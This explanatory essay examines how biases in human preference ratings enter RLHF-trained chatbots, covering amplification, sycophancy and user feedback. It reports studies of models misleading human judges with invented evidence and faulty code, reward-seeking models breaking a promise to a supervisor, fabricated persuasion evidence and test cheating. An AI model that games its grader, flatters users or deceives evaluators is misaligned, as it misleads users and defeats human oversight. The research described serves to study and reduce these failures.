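Raters flagged factual errors in cautious answers three times as often as in assertive ones, although the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious ones. Raters were judging whether the answers were true, so this difference is a bias, not a matter of taste. The researchers' own judgements aren't perfectly neutral. The cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but that doesn't explain why raters flagged more errors in them.

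More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall ratings from a separate group of raters. The correlation was 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assured. In an earlier experiment by the same team, factual errors lowered overall ratings far less than refusals did. A developer who collects only an overall preference may therefore learn little about accuracy.

Asking raters about accuracy separately reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly called these irrelevant but also rated them as less factual, perhaps because a bad impression on one question affected their answers to the others. Training raters and giving them examples might reduce this effect.

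The questions raters answer first also affect their overall scores. Raters who checked for a list of errors before giving an overall score tracked those errors more closely in their scores than raters who never saw the list. Some of this may be because people try to keep their answers consistent, but a checklist adds little work and directs raters' attention to things they otherwise skip.

### Agreement with the user

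Raters who imagine being the user may reward answers that agree with the user, because agreement is pleasant. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more empathetic than the other. They estimated that, with the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

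The same team also tested whether raters prefer correct answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. To find each convincing answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. These workers were not the people who held the mistaken beliefs, so the agreeing answers did not flatter them. The experiment shows that people sometimes fall for a well-argued falsehood, but it did not measure how much more they would like one that agreed with them.

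Agreement is also often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated appropriate agreement from the other kind. They had an AI grader, which matched people's labels about 92% of the time, judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

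| User's claim | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement looks harmless in Anthropic's dataset and Community Alignment, because it is strongest where the user has a point and weak or absent where a moral claim is invalid. In Chatbot Arena, it is strongest where the chatbot should push back. This may be because Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and subjects.

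Some evidence suggests that people who reward unwarranted agreement are making an error by their own standards. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. People who wanted a model that always agreed with them would be unlikely to describe it as less biased.

Raters can apparently tell validation from accuracy if the developer asks about both. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a human judge compared a very sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one on questions that contained a misconception. The judge rated the very sycophantic chatbot more validating 77% of the time and more accurate only 7% of the time. The comparison used one judge and two deliberately different chatbots, so real pairs would be harder to judge.

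Bhattacharjee's team suggests checking whether users' claims in a dataset are valid and reweighting the data before training, but didn't test this. Sharma's team tested a fix to the reward model. They inserted a message in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, and the reward model then selected less sycophantic ones. A reward model that always scored truthful answers highest would have done far better still. With thousands of answers to choose from, this ideal model selected a sycophantic one for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 75% for the model Anthropic used to train Claude 2.

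### Familiar wording

Raters also favour text that sounds familiar, according to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which calls this typicality bias and traces it to well-established findings in psychology. Researchers can measure familiarity using a language model that has had no post-training, because such a model gives conventional wording a high probability. Raters tended to choose the answer with the higher probability even when both were equally correct, according to a summary of the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would therefore still favour conventional answers.

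Raters' preferences may be why chatbots keep telling the same few jokes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how names such as Elara and Elias recur in AI-written stories, and cites a study that followed one model through its training. The model's answers stayed varied while it learned from example answers. Variety fell once it learned from preferences, and 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set then always got answers with the same meaning. Raters aren't always the cause, though. Other researchers traced the many stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that a model trained on examples can also end up with too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

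A rater can reasonably prefer a familiar phrase. This preference becomes a problem only when millions of people get the same story, which no rater sees because each one judges a single pair. A developer who wants variety has to ask raters about it directly, for instance by showing them two sets of five stories.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that changes neither the ratings nor the trained model. The user asks the chatbot for several answers with a probability for each, which brings out less typical ones. This resembles the request for four answers with "diverse values" that produced Community Alignment, and both methods work only when someone explicitly asks for a range of answers.

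### Order of presentation

Raters judge the second answer against the first, and a tired rater may not read the second fairly. It is unclear how strongly the order affects people who rate chatbots. The obvious test is to show a rater the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, tested only AI judges for this effect because people remember what they chose.

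Raters' memory is a problem only for measuring one person's bias. To measure the average bias, a developer can randomise the order of the two answers and count how often the first one wins. Any developer that records the order already has the data for this. Without bias, the first answer should win 50% of the time, and with 10,000 comparisons chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than one percentage point.

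The order of the answers can strongly sway AI judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator, trained on Anthropic's public dataset, that had mostly learned to pick whichever reply came first. It seemed to predict people's choices well because the researchers had always put the preferred reply first in the test. When they swapped the replies, its accuracy fell to 19.2%.

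They caught the mistake by scoring every pair in both orders. If $s(A,B)$ is how strongly an evaluator favours A when A comes first, and $s(B,A)$ how strongly it favours B when B comes first, then

$$\text{content} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}$$

A fair evaluator's judgments would not be affected by the order of the answers. For this evaluator, order had on average one and a half times as much effect as content.

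Shuffling the order of the answers is the standard remedy for order bias in human raters, and it takes almost no effort. It stops the bias from favouring one model, though it doesn't make any single choice fairer. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) had people rate several translations at once and let them change earlier ratings, which should help because raters form their standards as they go along.

### Answers the rater can't check

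All these influences get stronger when a rater can't tell which answer is right, because the rater can then choose only by length, tone and familiarity.

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on two tasks, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. One was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and the other was to write a program. People then judged answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

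| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained models were better at inventing evidence for wrong answers, and they argued more consistently than the untrained models, which sometimes contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tended to write. The judges were no less diligent with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds rather than 540) and writing more tests.

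Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the answers to about 87% of the questions couldn't be found. The reward models received none of the passage. A model trained under these conditions can only learn to sound right. They reran the training for the general reward model with whole passages, a newer model that could process them, and a prompt that let it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

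They didn't repeat the human study, the specialised reward model or the programming task, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Their rerun is strong evidence that Wen's figures overstate the effect of ordinary training when the model can find the correct answer. It doesn't remove the danger, and they don't claim that it does. Even a well-run developer will train on some questions that the model can't answer and the reward model can't judge, and on those a persuasive answer still scores higher than an admission of ignorance.

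Later work supports that worry without settling how common the problem is. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a model to persuade a listener in cases such as a murder trial from 1804, where it had a fixed list of evidence. The model began to make things up. When the researchers asked it about its claims outside the argument, it recognised only some of the unsupported ones, so they blame both deception and honest confusion. Persuasion was the intended goal of this training, however. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a more everyday version, in which an answer only looks sourced. Someone has to check the sources to tell it from a properly sourced answer, and developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

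The problem grows as models improve. Raters of early chatbots could spot a large share of the mistakes because many were blatant. Suppose that 20 answers in 100 are wrong, raters notice half of these, and training removes the errors they notice. The chatbot is now right 90% of the time, up from 80%, but raters can't find any of the remaining errors. Current models also write code, proofs and medical explanations that most raters could not have written and many can't follow, so many raters can no longer recognise a good answer on these subjects.

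### Helping the rater

Hiring specialists can help, as the physicians who could tell chatbots apart when laypeople couldn't show. But expertise doesn't help much if raters have no time to use it. The students in Wen's experiment knew Python and still approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs.

Giving raters more time should help. Groups of three to five people with no time limit chose the correct options for Wen's reading questions, so readers with enough time can settle such questions. But nobody in the study judged the trained model's answers without a time limit, so it is unclear how much of the effect more time would remove. If raters spent ten times as long on each comparison, the same budget would also pay for only a tenth as many.

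Raters can miss factual errors even when they are able to look things up. Hosking's raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they reported factual errors in only 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. The pay may explain the gap. Raters earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven or more kinds of error. A developer who wants facts checked has to pay for the time it takes, and could ask raters to paste in the page that confirmed or contradicted the claim.

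Splitting the task lets a rater judge pieces they can manage, such as one claim against one source or one function of a program. Wen's trained model wrote faulty programs with fewer separate functions, which left people fewer parts to check separately, so developers may want to reward answers that come in checkable parts. Long chains of steps are still a problem, because someone who judges each step correctly 95% of the time will get all of 20 steps right only 36% of the time, and a mistaken assumption may not show up in any single step.

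With AI-written critiques, raters check a list of possible faults from another model, which is much easier than searching for faults themselves. A rater with three minutes won't notice that a quotation is missing from a long passage, but can confirm it in seconds once told. But the critic may be wrong or biased. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge coding work by both models. In 18% of comparisons, both judges preferred their own family's work, while in only 5% both preferred the other family's. Using a critic from a different developer than the chatbot's seems a sensible precaution.

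Wen and colleagues list task splitting, critiques and debates between models as promising ways to help raters, but note that researchers have rarely tested them on subtle, misleading errors. For factual answers, critiques with sources seem to be the best value, because the rater can see the evidence and still makes the decision. Specialists are worth paying for when a rater would need training even to understand a critique.

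### Discounting suspicious choices

Instead of helping raters, a developer can trust some of their choices less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry formula (unrelated to the $\beta$ that limits a chatbot's drift), so that the chance of preferring answer 1 becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

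A high $\beta$ means that choices follow quality closely, and a $\beta$ of 0 means that they are coin flips. Developers normally use one value for everybody. Horter's team has an AI judge estimate the probability $D$ that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ (theta) is the level of suspicion at which discounting sets in and $k$ is how sharply it does. With a $\theta$ of 0.5 and a $k$ of 10, values chosen for illustration, a choice with a $D$ of 0.2 gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 and one with a $D$ of 0.9 gets 0.02. At the start of training the first choice pulls on the scores about 50 times as hard as the second. The judge looks at the answer the rater picked, not just at the question, so someone who avoids a trap that catches most people keeps full weight.

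The larger of two datasets had about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, such as anchoring. The researchers created labels in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A model trained on these labels in the standard way gave the right answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when trained with the varying $\beta$ and 42.4% without either kind of training.

No human rater took part, though, and a standard reward model was bound to fail when three-quarters of its labels were wrong. Real biases are usually weaker. In WebGPT, for example, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Raters also seldom have to choose between a right answer and a known fallacy. The method assumes that each biased choice hides a true preference that the rater would endorse on reflection. This is plausible when raters judge answers to a probability puzzle, but much less so when they judge the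 tone of a condolence letter.

The judge also has to be good. Suppose that discounted choices count for almost nothing and the rest count fully. If the judge is right in a share $a$ of cases and raters choose the biased answer 75% of the time, then the right answer has more weight behind it only if

$$0.25\,a > 0.75\,(1-a)$$

which means that $a$ must be above 75%. In general, the judge must be right more often than the raters are biased. The experiments fit this rough calculation. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, there was practically no gain.

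If the judge can recognise the biased answer this reliably, the developer could let it choose the better answer and do without the raters. The paper's main experiments compare the method with fixed and random values of $\beta$, not with training on the judge's own choices. The researchers also needed known right answers to tune $k$ and $\theta$, and 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger dataset to correct for biases that the judge consistently got backwards.

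Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's estimates, and by their measure the weighting still did more good than harm. But a judge's errors may be systematic. A judge that wrongly counts a preference for warmth as bias would discount every rater who wanted a warm answer, however many raters there were. The researchers acknowledge that letting a model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where decades of psychology have shown that people reason badly. That rule would permit discounting a choice based on a known fallacy, but not one that simply favours a longer, friendlier or more agreeable answer.

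## How does a small bias in ratings become a large one in the chatbot?

If 60% of raters prefer flattery, the chatbot can end up flattering users more than 60% of the time. The last step of RLHF makes higher-scoring answers more likely, even if they score only slightly higher, until the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot outweighs the gain in score.

### The effect of the drift penalty

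When training has gone as far as the penalty allows, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets how strict the drift penalty is, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To see why, suppose that one answer's score minus its penalty were higher than another's. Moving a little probability from the second answer to the first would then improve the total, so training wouldn't be finished. It finishes when every answer has the same score after the penalty, and only this formula achieves that.

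Suppose a chatbot gives half flattering answers and half plain ones, and raters prefer the flattering ones 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With a $\beta$ of 1, the trained chatbot flatters 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of flattery are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot flatters 98% of the time.

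| Raters' preference for flattery | Flattery before training | After, $\beta$ = 1 | After, $\beta$ = 0.2 | After, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 50% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55 to 45 | 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60 to 40 | 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |

This is probably part of why answers more than doubled in length in Singhal's experiment, even though raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time.

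Amplification also makes RLHF useful. If raters pick the correct answer only 60% of the time, the same amplification can lead the chatbot to give it 98% of the time. A developer who raises $\beta$ to suppress a bias therefore loses some of this benefit.

The value of $\beta$ means little by itself, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches the point the formula describes, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

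### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The share of endorsing answers then changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

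The covariance, calculated over the original chatbot's answers, is positive when endorsing answers tend to have large values of $e^{r/\beta}$. So training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the answers that endorse the error than among the rest. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity here, so in their paper a larger $\beta$ means stronger training.)

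Under weak training, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. If the original chatbot endorses the error with probability $p$, and the average scores of endorsing and correcting answers are $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$, the change is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

In the flattery example, the approximation gives a rise of 10 percentage points when $\beta$ is 1, which is correct. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives a rise of 101 points, which is impossible, so the approximation is no use for strong training.

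Strong training can even favor the kind of answer with the lower average score, because $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives enormous weight to the few highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth, which argues brilliantly for the error, scores 5. Endorsing answers average only 0.5, so a developer who compared only average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy. If the chatbot starts with an even split between the two kinds of answer, very weak training with a $\beta$ of 10 does reduce the share of endorsing answers slightly, to 49%. But with a $\beta$ of 1 their share rises to 85%, and nearly all of them are the brilliant kind.

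Shapira's team notes that training has little to amplify in a chatbot that almost never endorses an error, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. A low starting rate offers less protection under strong training. With the score gap of 0.41 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a chatbot that endorses the error 1% of the time before training does so 37% of the time afterward.

The paper also traces the gap in average scores back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an endorsing answer to a correction. Because this is an average of log-odds, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the endorsing answer 54% of the time, yet endorsing answers score 0.09 lower on average than corrections.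 So a count of how often raters reward agreement, like the percentages from Bhattacharjee's team, can't show whether training will increase or reduce it.

The covariance condition holds for any reward model, however bad, but assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. The link to the raters also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can match the raters' choices. The link can fail if those choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers construct a case with four possible answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour the endorsing answers by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour the corrections by 0.07.

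### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used trivia and common-misconception questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

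The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the harm comes from these. On the rest, the reward models favoured the correction, so training should make the chatbot *less* sycophantic there. The percentages were similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers checked this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the score gap predicts the direction of change, especially since a different model wrote the answers in this test. The researchers also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it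 was more sycophantic afterward.

Best-of-N can amplify a small bias more than training with a drift penalty does, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. If flattering answers always score higher than plain ones and the two kinds are equally common, the highest-scoring of four answers is flattering 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4$), whether raters preferred flattery 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

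The figure of 30% to 40% is rough. The instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer or more assertive, and the reward models' scores may reflect that style rather than the agreement. Some of the prompts are also odd. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a misconception. The three reward models are small by current standards, so the figure may not hold for those large developers use.

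### A penalty on agreement

Shapira's team proposes subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ (lambda) from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average among the others. In the example of flattery, $\lambda$ is 0.41, exactly the score gap, and the chatbot goes on flattering 50% of the time. Of all the chatbots that are no more sycophantic than the original, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits. In practice, a developer would use one penalty for all prompts with a false premise, set so that sycophancy doesn't rise on average.

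The penalty only returns the chatbot to where it was before training. If it endorsed half of users' misconceptions then, it will still endorse half of them afterwards, unless the developer sets a larger penalty.

It also needs software that can detect when an answer endorses the user's belief and when that belief is false. Endorsement is often implicit, and a chatbot trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. If the software marks a true belief as false, the chatbot is penalized for agreeing with it. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

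### Pushing too hard

Agreement is one of many things a reward model can overvalue. The more answers a developer searches through, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one got its score because of a mistake in the reward model. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above all other answers. If the developer picks the top-scoring of 16 answers, it will be nonsense 1.6% of the time and otherwise probably better than a random answer. If the developer picks from 1,000 answers, it will be nonsense 63% of the time.

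Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised chatbots against the smaller models. As optimisation went on, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the scores from the large model rose at first and then fell. Making the smaller models larger or training them on more comparisons reduced the effect.

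Newer methods seem to have the same weakness. In the 2026 experiments with rubrics, judges who worked without the rubric preferred the answers from before training. Collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano's team did, is a partial remedy because raters see the strange answers the chatbot has started to give. It doesn't help with a bias the raters share, since raters who like flattery will like the new flattery too.

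### Models that side with their grader

So far, the chatbot has only become more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. It might also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader (whatever scores its answers) will reward, and supplying that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

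*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model was taught about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task.

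| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model mostly did what the grader wanted. Leadership wanted honesty in the first condition and a finished task in the second, so a model that followed its developer's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. Results were similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports and in tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the gaps changed much less over training.

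The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tests models that learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one style choice, the grader's preference shifted an ordinary open model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For a second pair of models, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

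The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the grader in the documents was a program that scores code, not a person. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project from December 2026, the researcher vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. That could mean that some training doesn't produce reward-seeking, or that the model didn't learn the content of the invented documents. Højmark's team had to revise its documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and warns that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

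Arguments about why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot seeks the approval of human raters in this way. If one did, a bias in the ratings could spread further than the formula implies. A chatbot that had learned that raters like praise could praise work on any subject, whereas one that had learned only to praise poems might not praise business plans.

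### Other sources of sycophancy

Ratings aren't the only possible cause of sycophancy. Perez, Ringer and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that larger models repeated users' views back to them more often. Models without any RLHF did so about as much as models with it, so some of the tendency must come from the original training on text. Shapira and colleagues cite later studies that also found more sycophancy in larger models.

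This is compatible with amplification, because the formula multiplies the original probability by a factor that depends on the score. In the table of flattery rates, the same ratings and a $\beta$ of 1 produce a chatbot that flatters 60% or 14% of the time, depending on how often it flattered before training. A sycophantic chatbot is therefore weak evidence of biased raters. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF gives much better evidence. Shapira's team found an increase in one public model, which suggests that training contributed there.

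Developers can also counteract the tendency with training data. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. This kind of training makes a chatbot less likely to agree with an error, whatever caused the agreement. But if RLHF follows and the reward model still scores agreement higher, the same formula applies from the new starting point. With a score gap of 0.41 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, cutting flattery from 50% to 10% before RLHF only reduces the final rate from 98% to 87%, so the developer has to correct the scores as well.

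## What changes when the chatbot's own users supply the feedback?

Users who rate a chatbot's answers know what they wanted when they asked, which Ouyang's paid raters usually had to guess. They may also find out later whether the advice worked. Their feedback costs the developer very little and covers the subjects people bring to the chatbot. But most users never give any, those who do aren't typical, and they tend to reward whatever pleases them at the time. A developer also can't train its users or ask them to follow guidelines.

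### Thumbs, hearts and choices

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. This gives the developer the same kind of record as a paid comparison, except that the person choosing also wrote the prompt. Users may therefore be more likely than paid raters to prefer a flattering answer, as the votes in Chatbot Arena suggested.

A thumbs up rates one answer rather than comparing two, so the developer can't apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly. It can instead train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get a positive reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers got a heart, often at the end of a conversation. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal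 writing, while users have little reason to send one for a practical result such as a working spreadsheet formula.

The researchers combined this reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert raters' judgements. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

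| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and said goodbye more often. In the training data, answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users gave hearts when they were leaving. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for instance to a user typing gibberish. The heart model also marked down justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues write that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

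Such rare feedback is also noisy. A million prompts bring in about 1,000 hearts, so a 9.7% improvement means only about 97 more. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes the prompts are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few users gave many of the hearts.

### Signals from behaviour

Developers can avoid the shortage of feedback clicks by using what every user already does, such as replying, leaving or coming back the next day. This behaviour is hard to interpret, because a long reply may be an angry complaint and a user who leaves may have got what they needed.

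In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) compared several of these signals using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early public chatbot from Meta. For each signal, they trained a model to predict it, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies, and kept the one the model scored highest. Crowd workers then compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for bad behaviour.

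| What the chatbot tried to get | Lead over the original chatbot (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that provoking people is a good way to get them to answer. Aiming for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, but the researchers note that a chatbot trained this way may also avoid serious subjects.

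Return visits are a tempting signal because companies want them. Han's team found that new users who gave hearts to a share of answers 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers took this as a reason to train on hearts. But people who like the chatbot from the start may both send hearts and come back, and a return visit can reflect dependence as well as good help.

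### Why users give poor feedback

Users could also write what was wrong, which would give the developer much more information than a click. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work.

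The interviews pointed to four barriers to feedback. Chatbots lose track of the task, so people start a new chat or finish the job themselves without explaining the problem. Chatbots invent facts, and people in a hurry don't check them. Users can't always put a complaint into words, and the chatbot rarely asks what they mean. Many people just try again because they don't expect a detailed correction to be worth the effort. Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback at all.

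The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface designed to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a change, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the chatbot asked questions to sharpen a vague complaint. Twenty people did one writing task with each interface:

- The share of feedback messages that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%.
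- The share that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%.
- The share that was clearly worded rose from 78% to 85%, which could be chance.
- The average message grew from 242 characters to 585, though some of this may be quoted text, since the software attached the highlighted passage to each comment.

Giving better feedback took more work, and nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of getting it right was still on them. Participants didn't rate the finished texts or their own productivity reliably higher. They were volunteers recruited through technology companies and universities, and they knew they were in a study. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could train on highlighted passages and comments, which show where an answer went wrong, but they didn't test this.

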